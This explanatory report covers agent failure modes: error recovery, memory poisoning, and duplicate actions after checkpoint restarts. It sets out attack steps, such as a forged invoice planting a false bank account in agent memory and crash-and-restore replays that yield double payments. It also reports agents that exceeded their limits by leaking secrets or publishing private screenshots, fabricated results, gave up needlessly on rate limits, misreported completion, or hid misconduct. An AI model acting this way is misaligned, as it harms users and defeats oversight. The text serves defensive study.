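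Compared with the neutral message, advice lowered the success rate by 8.33 percentage points for GPT-4o mini, left it unchanged for GPT-4.1 mini and raised it by 1.06 points for GPT-4.1. Missing outcomes make the results for the two GPT-4.1 models inconclusive. In 20 pairs of runs, GPT-4o mini succeeded with the neutral message but failed with the advice, and all 20 involved rate limits. The advised agents called no further tools and reported that the task was incomplete, although waiting one to five seconds would have been enough. The advice ended by telling agents to report incomplete work if a required step remained blocked. That sentence may have caused the failures, but Gupta could not isolate its effect.

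When the permission was withdrawn, no agent could complete the task and the choice of message made no difference. Gupta acknowledges that stopping and reporting may then be appropriate, but it counts as a failure in the success rate.

How an agent responds to an error also depends on where the error appears in the conversation. Woo and colleagues tested 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, varying where the error appeared and whether the failed call stayed visible. When they left a temporary error in the tool's reply, where agents normally receive it, five of six mid-sized models retried the call in at most 37% of cases. Removing the failed call from the conversation made Llama models stop when they should have continued. The researchers avoided this by keeping the failed call and adding a message in the user role that described the error and the right next step.

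On ToolMaze, a benchmark of failing tools, the added message raised success on explicit errors by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for those with 32 to 70 billion. It brought no measurable gain on 24 other tasks that mixed visible failures with silent corruption. The message includes the correct response to the error, so the gains depend on software first classifying the error correctly. Software that misclassified a deliberate 403 as a temporary fault would advise the agent to keep trying.

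Several agent frameworks include recovery functions. Google's, for example, retries a failed tool up to three times and adds guidance. In an October 2026 survey, Woo and colleagues found no controlled evaluation of any of these functions.

### What newer models do better

Most of these experiments used small or older models, so their failure rates are a poor guide to current agents. The main exception is Gupta's later tests, which covered eight conditions, including requests that never reached GitLab and replies that were lost after GitLab had made the change. With only the harness's automatic recovery, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 completed every recoverable case whose outcome is known. GPT-4o mini reached the correct result in 67 of 96 runs, and in 82 when the harness added information about what had happened and advice on the next step.

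Newer models can still follow bad advice. In a separate experiment, GPT-6.1 Sol did worse with Gupta's original advice than with the neutral message in 17 pairs of runs and better in none. All 17 pairs involved bursts of server errors.

These findings come from one author, who has not released the code or full records, and no human checked the automatic labels. The tasks were short variations on a single GitLab workflow, with the text of the issue and report supplied in advance. The findings are good evidence that recent models can handle simple, visible faults, but much weaker evidence of how they would handle faults during a long task in an unfamiliar system. Because researchers chose the faults in all these experiments, the results cannot show how often agents fail in ordinary use.

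Progress on silent failures is less clear. DeepSeek-V4 had the lowest fabrication rate in Kaynar and colleagues' experiment, at 5.5%, but it fabricated answers in 27.2% of runs with partial data. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave almost as many correct answers as DeepSeek, yet its fabrication rate was 19.0%. An agent's success rate is therefore not enough to predict whether it will report a failure or fabricate an answer. Kaynar and colleagues did not test models as strong as Sol or Opus 5.5.

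### When recovery becomes a workaround

Persistence is useful after a temporary error, but it can lead an agent to use access nobody intended it to use. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes a quality assurance engineer who asked an AI coding assistant to review software changes. The project's instructions directed the assistant to a GitLab token in a configuration file that also held production passwords and credentials for two other systems, including one for human resources. In ten sessions over three weeks, the assistant read the whole file and sent its contents to an external AI service.

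When the assistant then encountered a new copy of the project without the file, it read out all of the computer's environment variables, which are settings that programs can look up and often include secrets. This exposed more passwords and tokens. The assistant later acknowledged that it had leaked secrets and recommended replacing them.

The account comes from NordLayer, a security vendor whose monitoring product, AI Scout, observed the session. NordLayer benefits if companies worry about such incidents, and TechRadar names neither the affected company nor the assistant, so outsiders cannot check the details. A single case also cannot show how common the behaviour is.

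Still, the case helps distinguish recovery from an unauthorised workaround. The instructions gave the assistant a reason to use one GitLab token. Looking for the file in a neighbouring folder, checking for a single variable with the token's name, or telling the engineer that the file was missing would have stayed within that purpose. Reading every variable went beyond it, even though the computer allowed the command and, as far as TechRadar reports, no rule forbade it. An agent therefore cannot tell whether a step is authorised by seeing whether it works. If the bookkeeping agent lost its bank key, it could ask the harness to load the key again, but it should not search old e-mails for an employee's banking password.

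The people involved share the blame because they had stored the token in the same file as production passwords. As a result, the assistant exposed secrets for weeks while following the project's instructions. In another NordLayer incident, an assistant could not reach a company's internal documentation through its MCP connection. The employee asked whether a new API token would provide another route, and the assistant confirmed that it did. The idea came from the employee, although TechRadar describes the incident as an agent bypassing company restrictions.

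A missing feature can prompt a workaround too. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents inadvertently leak 13,000+ internal screenshots from 300 organizations* covers a report by Glow, another security vendor, on coding agents that had to show reviewers images of their changes. The command-line tool they used could not attach images in private GitHub repositories, so the agents put the images in public ones. In a passage of reasoning that Glow published, an agent considered that reviewers had to see the images and that the private repository could contain only one particular file. A new public repository met both requirements, and the passage does not mention confidentiality. In one case, agents saved the workaround as a skill, a set of reusable instructions. Many agents then followed it for every development ticket and exposed features months away from release.

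## How do an agent's memory and records become wrong?

A misread invoice leads the bookkeeping agent to make one wrong payment. But if the agent saves the misreading in its memory file, it can make the same wrong payment every month, and nothing in the later sessions will look unusual.

### One record from writing to deletion

Suppose a supplier called Dahl Printing sends its first invoice in January. The agent records that Dahl's bank account ends in 4417 and that its invoices are due after 30 days. This record can go wrong at every stage of its creation and use, even without an attacker.

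The agent may record something incorrectly to begin with. If Dahl asks for the January invoice to be paid within a week because of a public holiday, the agent might save one week as Dahl's usual payment term.

As the memory file grows, the harness has the model summarise it. The summary may read "Dahl Printing, monthly invoice, pay to usual account" and leave out the account number. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026), a survey of research on agents that keep state between sessions, warns that a summary can score well on general tests of recall and still lack the identifier that a later action needs. It cites LifeDialBench, a simulation of a year of conversations, on which elaborate memory systems that discarded detail did worse than a plain search over the original text.

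When an agent's memory is too long to fit in its context, the agent must search it, and many harnesses pick the notes closest in meaning to the current task. A search for Dahl Printing may return Dahl Plumbing's account. A search may also rank an old note above a newer correction because the old wording matches the task better.

Dahl changes banks in June and tells the accountant by letter. The agent's note of Dahl's bank details was correct in January but is now stale, so the next payment goes to a closed account. In STALE, a benchmark for this problem described by Ding and colleagues, agents frequently acted on memories that were no longer true.

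The accountant then gives the agent the new account, which ends in 6082. Two workers have the memory file open. Worker A changes Dahl's account and saves the file. Worker B, still holding the old version, adds a remark about another supplier and saves its whole copy, which brings back 4417. A plain text file has no check against such lost updates. Databases prevent them by numbering each version and refusing a save based on an old one, so Worker B would have to reload the current version and repeat its change.

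Deletion can also fail. When the company stops using Dahl, the agent removes the entry, but the account number remains in a monthly summary, in the search index and in an unfinished task. Ding and colleagues point out that some systems that "forget" a record only lower its rank, so the right query still finds it. The agent can also copy the number back into the main file the next time it summarises its notes.

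### How a hostile note gets into memory

In memory poisoning, an attacker deliberately exploits the same stages. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for such attacks, describes an agent's memory with two operations. After session t, the memory system computes Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ), where U is the update, Mₜ₋₁ is the previous memory and τₜ is the record of the session, including tool results. Before session t, it retrieves cₜ = ρ(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ), the stored notes that the search ρ selects for the new task xₜ. The attacker can alter something a tool returns in one session, but can't change the operator's standing instructions, the user's requests, the memory software or any later tool result.

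For the bookkeeping agent, one e-mail is enough. Assume that Dahl has not changed banks and its real account still ends in 4417:

1. On 3 March an attacker sends an invoice in Dahl's name. It mentions that Dahl's account now ends in 9920 and asks customers to update their records.
2. The mail tool returns the text, which becomes part of τ for that session. The agent recognises the invoice as a duplicate and does not pay it.
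3. At the end of the session the model saves what seems useful, including "Dahl Printing's account now ends in 9920".
4. On 28 March the real Dahl sends an invoice for $640. The harness retrieves the note, and the agent pays the attacker.

The task, the invoice and the tool results in the last session are all genuine, so a filter that searches them for hostile instructions finds nothing. Step 3 also hides where the claim came from. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) calls this laundering, where the agent rewrites untrusted text in its own words and the result reads like one of its own harmless notes.

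### What attackers need, and how often they succeed

Early attacks on agent memory often required the attacker to have broad access. AgentPoison (2024) put corrupted records directly into an agent's memory or knowledge base and used a trigger to make the agent retrieve them. In MINJA (2025), the attacker is an ordinary user who shares the agent's memory with other users and needs only to send the agent normal queries. These queries lead the agent to save plausible but misleading reasoning, which it then imitates when responding to another user.

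The developers of MINJA, a memory injection attack, claimed that it got their content into memory in over 95% of attempts and achieved its goal in over 70% on most datasets. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) argues that they tested it largely under idealised conditions.

Work from 2026 focused more on products in use and on attackers who can only supply content for the agent to read. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) used hostile external content to make ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini store invented facts about a user, which could influence answers long after the content was gone. The same attack texts worked across these products.

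*MemPoison* (2026) gives the clearest rates for memory poisoning. Without an attack, the ten agents it tested answered 91% to 97% of cases correctly. With no defence in place, poisoning corrupted 55% to 67% of cases. Content from a tool or another agent did more damage than content typed by the user, which is a particular risk for agents that regularly read e-mail from strangers.

The form of storage also mattered. Agents that kept incoming text in intact pieces were the most vulnerable. Summarizing the text weakened the attack somewhat, and splitting it into separate facts weakened it further. Although a summary can dilute a hostile passage, it no longer shows where the remaining content came from.

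*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) compared two agent programs, OpenClaw and Hermes. In both programs, instructions that attackers planted in one session influenced a later session, for every class of attack tested. Hermes was considerably more vulnerable, partly because it loads its stored memory into the standing instructions at the start of each session, so it reads a poisoned note even if no search retrieves it.

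Success rates for memory poisoning are hard to compare across papers because they measure different steps of the attack. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* calculates its rate of later success only from cases where the poison had already reached memory. If half of all attempts reached memory and 40% of those later took effect, the attacker would succeed in 20% of attempts, but a paper could report 50%, 40% or 20% as the success rate.

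### Why filters miss false facts

Most defenses against hostile text look for instructions, so they can miss false information that contains none, such as a wrong bank account number. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) added false statements to an established memory benchmark and put a content filter in front of the memory. The filter blocked none of the 360 poisoned entries.

*Utility Under Attack* then tried ranking notes by source as well as by similarity, to push content from untrusted channels lower in the search results. This did no better than having no defence, statistically (p = 0.80). Suppose a note's score is its similarity to the task, plus a bonus w if it comes from a trusted source. The false note about Dahl has a similarity of 0.80, and the true one, from a trusted source, has 0.75. With w = 0.03, the true note scores 0.78 and still ranks below the false one. With w = 0.30, it ranks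 above the false one, but any trusted note with a similarity of 0.70 now scores 1.00 and ranks above an accurate note from a supplier's e-mail at 0.95. The agent then overlooks nearly everything suppliers write. The paper concludes that, for the similarities it measured, this kind of scoring has no usable setting.

It also criticises the usual measure, the attack success rate. A memory that never found anyone's bank details would get a perfect score because the agent could not pay the attacker, but the agent could not pay Dahl either. A useful test must therefore also report how well the memory works, both with and without an attack.

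Some defences look for unusual behaviour instead of suspicious wording. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting is Not Always Bad*, weakly reactivate stored memories with small disturbances, look for abnormal patterns of activation, and suppress the memories that produce them. They report that this cut the success of backdoor attacks by more than 95%, but claim only "competitive" robustness against injection attacks. The injection result is more relevant to the note about Dahl, because a backdoor depends on an artificial trigger and the note is an ordinary sentence that the agent retrieves for an ordinary reason.

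*Hidden in Memory* had more success with simple classifiers trained on the model's internal activations, which separated poisoned from clean examples with scores of 0.93 to 0.99, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Scores fell to between 0.74 and 0.85 when the researchers transferred a classifier to another model. A company that rents its model cannot see the activations, so it would depend on the provider to run such a classifier. Giving the assistant extra instructions as a defence worked inconsistently across models and was unreliable when attackers adapted.

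### Six properties of a stored item

Ding and colleagues argue that researchers have concentrated on whether agents remember things and neglected whether agents should act on what they remember. They ask six questions about every item an agent stores, and the note about 9920 does badly on all six.

| Property | Question | The note about Dahl's account |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Who or what permits this item to influence an action? | Nobody. The agent adopted it from an e-mail |
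| Scope | For which users, tasks, tools and periods may the agent use it? | It has no limits |
| Mutability | Can somebody revise, replace or lock it? | Any session can overwrite it |
| Provenance | Which source, date and changes produced it? | The summary dropped them |
| Recoverability | Can the operator undo it and the decisions that followed? | Only by searching the bank statements by hand |
| Actionability | Is it evidence, a preference, a policy, a skill or a commitment to act? | It is evidence at most, but the agent uses it to direct payments |

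Most memory systems explicitly store only the content of a note. Without the other fields, an operator can't enforce the five rules, or invariants, that Ding and colleagues want every later change to respect:

- Authority monotonicity: an item may influence an action only under a permission that still applies, and that permission never widens unnoticed. If the accountant once allowed early payment to Dahl and then withdrew it, the old note no longer counts.
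- Scope non-expansion: summarising or copying never extends an item to new users or tasks. An exception for Dahl must not become an exception for all suppliers.
- Provenance preservation: a summary keeps enough about its sources for somebody to check and correct it.
- Deletion propagation: deleting an item also removes it from summaries, indexes and other copies.
- Rollback traceability: every action keeps a link to the records that justified it, so that the company can find each payment that relied on 9920.

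An agent that forgets everything after each task satisfies all five automatically. It would also have to ask for Dahl's account number every month.

Ding and colleagues classified 435 works by the stages of a record's life they address. Of these, 269 address retrieval and 200 address writing. Only 27, or about 6%, offer any form of rollback, and none reports how often recovery succeeded after corruption or what resources it required.

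The exact count of 27 is uncertain. A second person coded a sample of 236 works without seeing the first labels, and the two coders agreed on 11 of the 19 works that either had marked as offering rollback. The contrast with retrieval is much more certain, since even triple the count would be less than a third of the 269 works. The choice of works doesn't easily explain the contrast either, because the team made extra searches for research on rollback, deletion and permissions, which should have raised the count.

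But the survey covers a selection of literature, much of it recent preprints, so the 6% does not measure the share of agents in use that have backups. The figure also combines restoring a stored fact, reversing a half-finished workflow, and undoing an outside effect such as a payment. The last is the hardest and, according to the survey, rarer than the total suggests.

Some of the gap has an innocent explanation, which Ding and colleagues discuss. Much of what agents store is disposable, and overwriting a wrong preference is easier than building a mechanism to reverse it. Overwriting is enough for the layout of a monthly report, but replacing a wrong bank account number doesn't reverse payments already sent to it.

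### A year of running a vending machine

Studies of poisoning rarely show what happens to an agent's beliefs over months of routine work. *Vending-Bench* (2025) had agents run a simulated vending machine. Each sub-task was very simple, but performance often deteriorated over time. Some runs derailed after the agent misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order, and others ended in what the paper calls "meltdown" loops.

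In one run of a simulated vending machine business, Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated goods as delivered when they had not arrived. It failed to stock the machine and eventually decided to close the business. When the simulation kept charging the $2 daily fee, the agent treated the charges as a crime and tried to report them to the FBI. Checking the storage inventory would have corrected the first mistake. These breakdowns had no clear connection with when the agents' context windows filled up, so larger context windows would probably not have prevented them.

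Andon Labs, the evaluation company behind the benchmark, has since made the task harder. *Vending-Bench 2* adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and trusted suppliers that go out of business, but it also gives agents better tools for notes and reminders. Each agent starts with $500 and has a simulated year, or 3,000 to 6,000 messages, to make money. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* quotes Andon Labs on a run in which GPT-5.1 paid a supplier before it had an order specification, only to learn that the supplier had closed.

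Newer models do far better. In mid-November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led with a balance of $16,484, just ahead of GPT-6 Astra with $15,515, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news item. According to Andon Labs, the best models use their tools at a steady rate all year and show no sign of deterioration, so the collapses of 2025 are no longer typical of the best models. But Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, nearly four times the leader's balance.

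Models still misremember prices "all the time", according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Andon Labs therefore counts a false price as a lie only if the true price was in the model's context or the model's reasoning shows that it made the figure up. Grok 4.7 also preserved misconduct in its notes by recording the hiding of duplicate shipments as a policy.

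A final balance alone can't measure an agent's memory. Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth with $9,628, and 新智元 mentions its poor memory as one cause among several. The model also placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices, paid 40% more than necessary for the same goods, and suspected that bankrupt suppliers and complaining customers were part of a test. It was partly right, since both appear in the benchmark's description.

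### Protecting the supplier's account number

The bookkeeping company could have stopped the false note at several points, though each remedy costs something and most would fail alone.

The first is for the harness itself to record where every note came from, because the model may drop the source when it rewrites the text. The note about 9920 would then carry the e-mail's identifier, sender and date, and so would any summary that used it. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) tested parts of such a design separately. Filtering by source after an ordinary summary failed, because the summary had already lost the source. Readable source labels did not stop the agent from acting on hostile notes. A gate that checked permission just before each action stopped the attacks. Without reliable source labels, however, it also blocked actions that users had properly confirmed, so the design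 needs both the labels and the gate.

A gate that never accepts information from e-mail would be too strict, since suppliers do change banks. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* criticises an earlier design, MemLineage, for never letting an agent act on information from untrusted sources, even when it is legitimate. The company could let the accountant approve a new account after phoning the supplier on a number from the original contract. If the company has 200 suppliers and 5% change banks each year, the accountant would make ten calls a year. Confirming every payment would take much more time, and the accountant would soon start approving payments without checking them.

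The note should stay in quarantine until the accountant has called. The agent can see there that somebody has claimed a change, but it cannot use the note to make a payment. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) proposes a similar separation. New notes start as untrusted candidates, and the harness promotes only short, structured entries to trusted memory. This keeps facts apart from instructions, because a field for an account number cannot hold "pay Dahl's invoices without asking". However, trusted memory can then no longer hold free-form remarks, some of which are useful. The unverified number 9920 also fits the field, so the accountant still has to call. Dahl's 30-day term leaves enough time for that, but a supplier that demands payment within two days may have to wait.

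Expiry dates help with stale facts, but they add work. If each account number expires after 90 days, a company with 200 suppliers must make about 800 checks a year, compared with 200 if it checks annually. Expiry offers little protection against poisoning because the false note is the newest one. It could help the attacker if Dahl's genuine entry expired first and left 9920 as the only account on file.

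Checking notes against the service before acting catches other errors. To find out whether the company has paid an invoice, the agent should check the bank's list of transactions instead of relying on memory. Some banks also compare the payee's name with the account holder's, which could expose 9920 if the account is in a stranger's name. Each check adds a request and another service that may be down when a payment is due. The check also has to use a source independent of the claim. Searching the mailbox for confirmation of Dahl's new account would only turn up the attacker's e-mail again.

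Suppose the source labels are the only one of these measures in place when Dahl asks in May about two unpaid invoices. The company blocks payments to 9920 and uses the e-mail's identifier to find the note and everything the agent derived from it, including summaries, index entries and open tasks. It corrects them all and reinstates 4417. If each payment is linked to the notes behind it, the company can also see that two payments of $640 went to the wrong account. Restoring the whole memory file from 2 March would be quicker, but it would erase two months of correct notes and could lead the agent to repeat work. Neither method recovers the $1,280, so the company has to ask the bank, which may be able to return the money if the attacker has not yet moved it.

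## What goes wrong when an interrupted agent is restarted?

A harness can save a checkpoint, which is a copy of the agent's state, and restart the agent from it after a crash. On a long task this avoids repeating hours of work, but the checkpoint covers only what the harness stores. Suppose the harness saves a checkpoint of the bookkeeping agent at 10:00, and the agent pays Dahl Printing $640 at 10:01 and crashes at 10:02. The bank has already sent the money, but the restarted agent continues from its 10:00 state, in which the invoice is unpaid, so it pays Dahl again unless something stops it.

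### Saving before or after the payment

A program can roll back its own state after a crash, but it can't take back what it has already sent to the outside world. Computer scientists have studied this as the output commit problem since the 1980s. The goal is exactly-once execution, in which each action takes effect once, however often the program crashes and restarts.

Moving the checkpoint does not achieve this. If the harness saves "paid" after the payment, a crash in between leads to a second payment. If it saves "paid" first, a crash in between leaves Dahl unpaid while the company's records show a payment. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, tried both orders on 96 workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed resources, and interrupted each between the action and the save. Saving afterwards failed in 90 cases and saving first failed in 93.

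### A new reference number after the restart

Many payment services solve the problem for ordinary programs with an idempotency key, an identifier sent with a request so that the service carries out the request only once, even if it receives several copies. If a program sends a $640 payment with the key A17, gets no answer and sends the same request again, the service returns the result of the first payment. Stripe, a payment company, also rejects a request that reuses a key with different payment details.

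The protection works only if the program sends the same key again. An ordinary program can store the key or calculate it from saved data, and the same code then produces the same request. An agent's model writes the request afresh after a restart. If the model also makes up the key, it will probably make up a different one. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, show how a dishonest payee could exploit this:

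1. A user asks the agent to send $500 to Bob, and the framework saves a checkpoint before the transfer.
2. The agent generates a random reference number, and the bank pays Bob $500.
3. The agent asks a receipt service to confirm the payment. Bob controls that service, and its malformed reply crashes the agent.
4. The framework restores the checkpoint. The agent requests the transfer again with a new reference number.
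5. The bank finds no earlier payment with that number and pays another $500, so Bob has $1,000.

Each transfer looks legitimate in the bank's records, and Bob can cause another crash to get another payment. An attacker using this method with a $640 invoice could collect three payments a day from the bookkeeping company without exceeding its $2,000 limit.

Zheng and colleagues tested the attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the open model Qwen3-32B with a simulated bank. The agent paid twice in all ten runs that restored a checkpoint and in none of the ten that didn't. This is good evidence that the restore caused the duplicate payments, but a test of one model in one prepared scenario can't establish a general rate.

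Such differences between requests don't always occur, although Zheng and colleagues call them inevitable. Khatchadourian (2026) studied whether financial agents can reproduce a past decision and found that most deployments gave inconsistent results on identical inputs. But models with 7 to 20 billion parameters were fully consistent when he tested them without tools.

Agents also reuse keys more reliably when they can still see them. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) made requests time out while the agent's conversation continued. When agents repeated a request that was still on its way, they used the original key 432 times and a new one twice. A restored agent has often lost the part of the conversation that contained the key. In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) cite an experiment with crashes around tool calls in which agents generated new keys in 29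 of 66 recoveries.

### Approvals that work more than once

A restart can also restore an approval the agent has already used. In another scenario by Zheng and colleagues, a manager approves the deletion of one customer's data and the agent carries it out. A malicious employee then resets the agent to its state just after the approval and tells it to delete a different customer's data. The agent now has the approval again but no record of having used it.

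Whether an approval can be reused this way depends on how the service checks it. A stateless check verifies only the approval's cryptographic signature, which stays valid no matter how many times the approval is presented. A stateful check also consults a list of approvals that have already been used. The attack succeeded in both trials with stateless checking and in none with stateful checking. Two trials are few, but the result follows almost directly from how the checks work.

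Wu and colleagues got an agent to pay an invoice twice on one approval, without a malicious employee. They built an invoice workflow in LangGraph, a widely used agent framework, in which one step made the payment and then fetched a receipt. LangGraph saved its progress only after the whole step had finished. After the bank had paid, the attacker's receipt service returned an error, so LangGraph went back to the last checkpoint, which was after the user's approval but before the payment. The agent then paid again under the same approval because the workflow had no stable idempotency key.

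One approval can trigger the same action repeatedly even without a rollback. In *Resume Means Resume*, Khan (2026) had up to 16 processes resume the same waiting LangGraph workflow at once. With 16 processes and no delay between them, the approved action ran 16 times in each of ten repetitions. Any process that arrived while the action was still running could start it again, so the problem is worse when, for example, a bank is slow to respond. Khan fixed this by making each process claim the approval in a shared database before running the action. Only one process then ran it, because the database check stopped the others before they started.

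Correcting an approval was unsafe too. The accountant might approve a payment of $640, notice that the invoice is for $460, and answer again from the same checkpoint with the right figure. In Khan's live tests, LangGraph kept the first answer in all 80 runs with two Claude models. The tool ran a second time with the old value, so the accountant would have paid $640 twice.

### What frameworks promise and what they do

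Zheng and colleagues surveyed 12 agent frameworks and coding tools and found reports of repeated or unreversed actions in every one, including duplicate e-mails and charges. None enforced exactly-once execution of tool calls. The survey counts complaints, whose number depends partly on how many people use a product, and some of them concern duplicates unrelated to a restart.

Khan instead ran fixed tests on five frameworks, mostly without a language model, so that any repetition came from the framework itself.

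| Framework | What its documentation says | What happened when Khan resumed a run |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.9 | Completed steps do not run again | True after a pause for approval; after a crash, a completed step ran again |
| CrewAI 1.15.2, with checkpoints | Completed work does not run again | A completed step ran again |
| LlamaIndex Workflows 2.22.2 | Work before a pause may run again, so developers must make it safe to repeat | In the pattern this warning covers, the work ran again |
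| pydantic-graph 1.107.1 | Interrupted runs can resume | After a crash in the middle of a step, the run could not resume |
| AutoGen AgentChat 0.7.5 | Developers save and restore the state themselves | Restoring the same state twice repeated no action |

A developer who moves a payment workflow from one framework to another can therefore lose a protection without seeing an error. The CrewAI failure is particularly hard to detect because the framework rebuilt its state from the beginning. Its own counter showed the correct total, and the duplicate appeared only in Khan's separate log of external actions. An operator testing for double payments has to check the bank's records.

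### Harm in ordinary runs

Wu and colleagues also restored random checkpoints in 1,735 benchmark runs on five frameworks. In 2.3% of the runs, the rollback erased the agent's record of an external action but did not undo the action. The rate is low mainly because few of the tasks acted on outside services, so we can infer little from it about an agent that pays invoices every day. When agents redid the work that followed the checkpoint, their results differed in ways that mattered to the task in about two thirds of the runs.

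The outside world may also have changed since the checkpoint, so a repeated action can have a different effect. In one of Wu and colleagues' attacks, the coding agent Cline set up mail forwarding on a test mailbox and then selected a real mailbox to inspect it. The attacker caused an error, and the user restored Cline's task history to the point before the forwarding command. The mail service still had the real mailbox selected, so when Cline repeated the command, it forwarded real mail.

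Trofimov and Novikov studied naturally occurring failures in recorded runs from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code that operates simulated apps. When such code fails halfway, some of its actions have already taken effect, and the agent then writes a new version. The researchers estimate that 24.6% of these recoveries left harmful effects, with a 95% interval of 15.6% to 34.4%. In the 30 harmful cases they confirmed, the agent repeated an action in 20, deleted existing data in four and made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product, in six.

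These agents could still read their own earlier code, so a full conversation history does not prevent duplicates either. The figure probably overstates the risk with current models, because only nine of the 200 sampled cases involved models from 2026. Nearly all confirmed cases came from a shopping app.

### Keys that the harness controls

The most reliable remedy is for the harness to create the idempotency key, store it before the call and attach it to every attempt. Trofimov and Novikov instead asked the model to label its own actions, in a pilot with 17 cases and one model. The model gave the same operation a new identifier when it retried, and the labels did not measurably reduce harm.

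Li measured the value of keys in simulations of six services. At first, only two of the 11 kinds of action that needed a key accepted one. Li then changed the services so that all of them did, and in a further condition had the harness attach keys automatically. The table gives the share of runs with a duplicate, pooled over four models:

| Fault | Few actions accept keys | All accept keys | All accept keys, and the harness attaches them |
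|---|---|---|---|
| The action succeeded but the reply got lost | 9% | 4% | 0% |
| The action succeeded but the service reported an error | 21% | 6% | 0% |
| The request timed out and took effect later | 61% | 9% | 7% |
| A batch stopped halfway | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| The network delivered the request twice | 74% | 7% | 0% |

Li recommends that the harness also replace any key the model supplies on a repeat. This should remove the remaining duplicates, but it was not tested. The larger obstacle is that an operator can't add keys to a service that doesn't accept them.

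The harness must also recognise when two differently worded requests are the same action. It could calculate the key from the request's content, such as the recipient and amount, but Dahl may send two genuine invoices for $640 in one month, and the second would go unpaid. Trofimov and Novikov found this problem when they applied content-based keys to their recorded runs. The keys would have caught every harmful action in 14 to 18 of the 30 harmful recoveries, but in 30 runs they would also have matched actions that the task required. For invoices, the supplier's name and invoice number make a better key, because they identify the debt.

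### Logs and durable execution

A log of completed actions helps where a service accepts no keys. Zheng and colleagues propose ACRFence, a defence that would record every irreversible call outside the agent. After a restart, a second language model would compare each new request with the log. If the request had the same meaning as an earlier one, ACRFence would return the recorded result. If the recipient had changed, it would block the request until somebody explicitly started a new branch of work. Zheng and colleagues did not implement ACRFence, and they acknowledge that the second model could misjudge a request or that an attacker could deceive it. Like a checkpoint, a log can also miss a payment if a crash comes after the payment but before the log entry.

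Durable execution engines, such as Temporal, store the result of each step a program finishes. After a crash, the engine reruns the program but supplies the stored results instead of repeating those steps. Zheng and colleagues point out that this assumes the program makes the same requests each time. An operator can meet that condition by storing the model's replies as step results too, so that the engine reuses the original payment request instead of asking the model for another. The step that was running during the crash has no stored result, so the engine has to repeat it, and the repeat still needs a key that the bank recognises.

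### Asking the service first

Before repeating a payment, the agent can ask the bank whether the first one went through. In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) found that such a check led to substantially fewer duplicates than retrying without checking. In Li's experiment, the six strongest models usually checked without being specifically told to. They made a duplicate in only 0.5% of runs in which the action had succeeded but the reply was lost.

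When the first request was still on its way, the same models made duplicate payments in 56% of runs. The bank correctly reported no payment, the agent sent another, and then both arrived. Li proves that no amount of checking can rule this out. Until a delayed request arrives, the agent can't tell it from a lost one. To make sure a lost payment gets made, the agent must eventually resend the request, and if the original was only delayed and arrives afterward, the payment happens twice.

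Waiting solves the problem if the service guarantees a maximum delay. When every late request took 90 seconds, a harness that waited two minutes before checking got 99% of runs right. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, a harness that waited up to an hour got 84% right, and the average run took 50 minutes. A harness that attached keys got 94% right in a minute and a half.

A check can also miss the earlier action if the service's records are out of date. Agents that could look up their earlier action made more duplicates than agents that couldn't, which usually asked a person instead. Automatic retries were worse than either. When the harness repeated failed requests without telling the model, the share of correct runs fell from 72% to 50%. The company also can't rely on the agent to mention a duplicate, because in 90% of the runs that produced one, the agent reported the task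 as completed.

### Refunds and records of spent approvals

If a duplicate has already happened, the agent can try a compensating action, such as a refund, to offset it. Some actions have no good counterpart. Nobody can unsend an e-mail, and after a duplicate bank transfer the company may have to ask Dahl to return $640 or deduct it from the next invoice. The agent also has to know which actions took effect, or it may reverse something that was correct. In three of Trofimov and Novikov's cases, a recovering agent emptied a shopping cart that the user had filled before the run.

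Keeping a list of spent approvals on the server prevents reuse, as long as a restart does not also roll back the list. Zheng and colleagues cite a bug report about HashiCorp Vault, a program for storing secrets, in which a single-use token reappeared after an administrator restored a saved copy of the database. A strict list can also block a legitimate retry if the service marks the approval as spent and then crashes before paying. Tying the approval to one idempotency key avoids this, because the service can then accept a retry of the same payment while refusing any other.

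### Restarting the bookkeeping agent

A safe restart depends on what the harness does before the crash. When the agent requests a payment, the harness first writes an entry in a database that it never rolls back. The entry has the status "pending" and contains the supplier, invoice number, amount, account, approval and idempotency key. The database rejects a second entry for the same supplier and invoice number. The harness then sends the payment and changes the status to "paid" when the bank confirms it.

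After a crash, the harness proceeds as follows:

1. It makes sure that the old process has stopped and takes a lock in the database, so that only one copy of the agent restarts.
2. It restores the checkpoint but keeps the payment database as it is, and blocks new payments for the moment.
3. It asks the bank about every pending entry and marks those that the bank has carried out as paid.
4. If the bank has no record of a payment, the harness checks that the approval still stands and sends the stored request again with the same key. The model does not rewrite it. If the bank does not accept keys, or no longer remembers this one, the harness waits for the bank's maximum processing time and asks again. If the bank states no maximum, the accountant decides.
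5. It checks everything else that may have changed since the checkpoint, including permissions, suppliers' bank details and the selected mailbox.
6. It adds the payments made since the checkpoint to the model's context and lets the agent continue.
7. If the agent requests a payment that is already in the database, the harness returns the recorded result. If the amount or account differs from the entry, the harness refuses the request and alerts the accountant.

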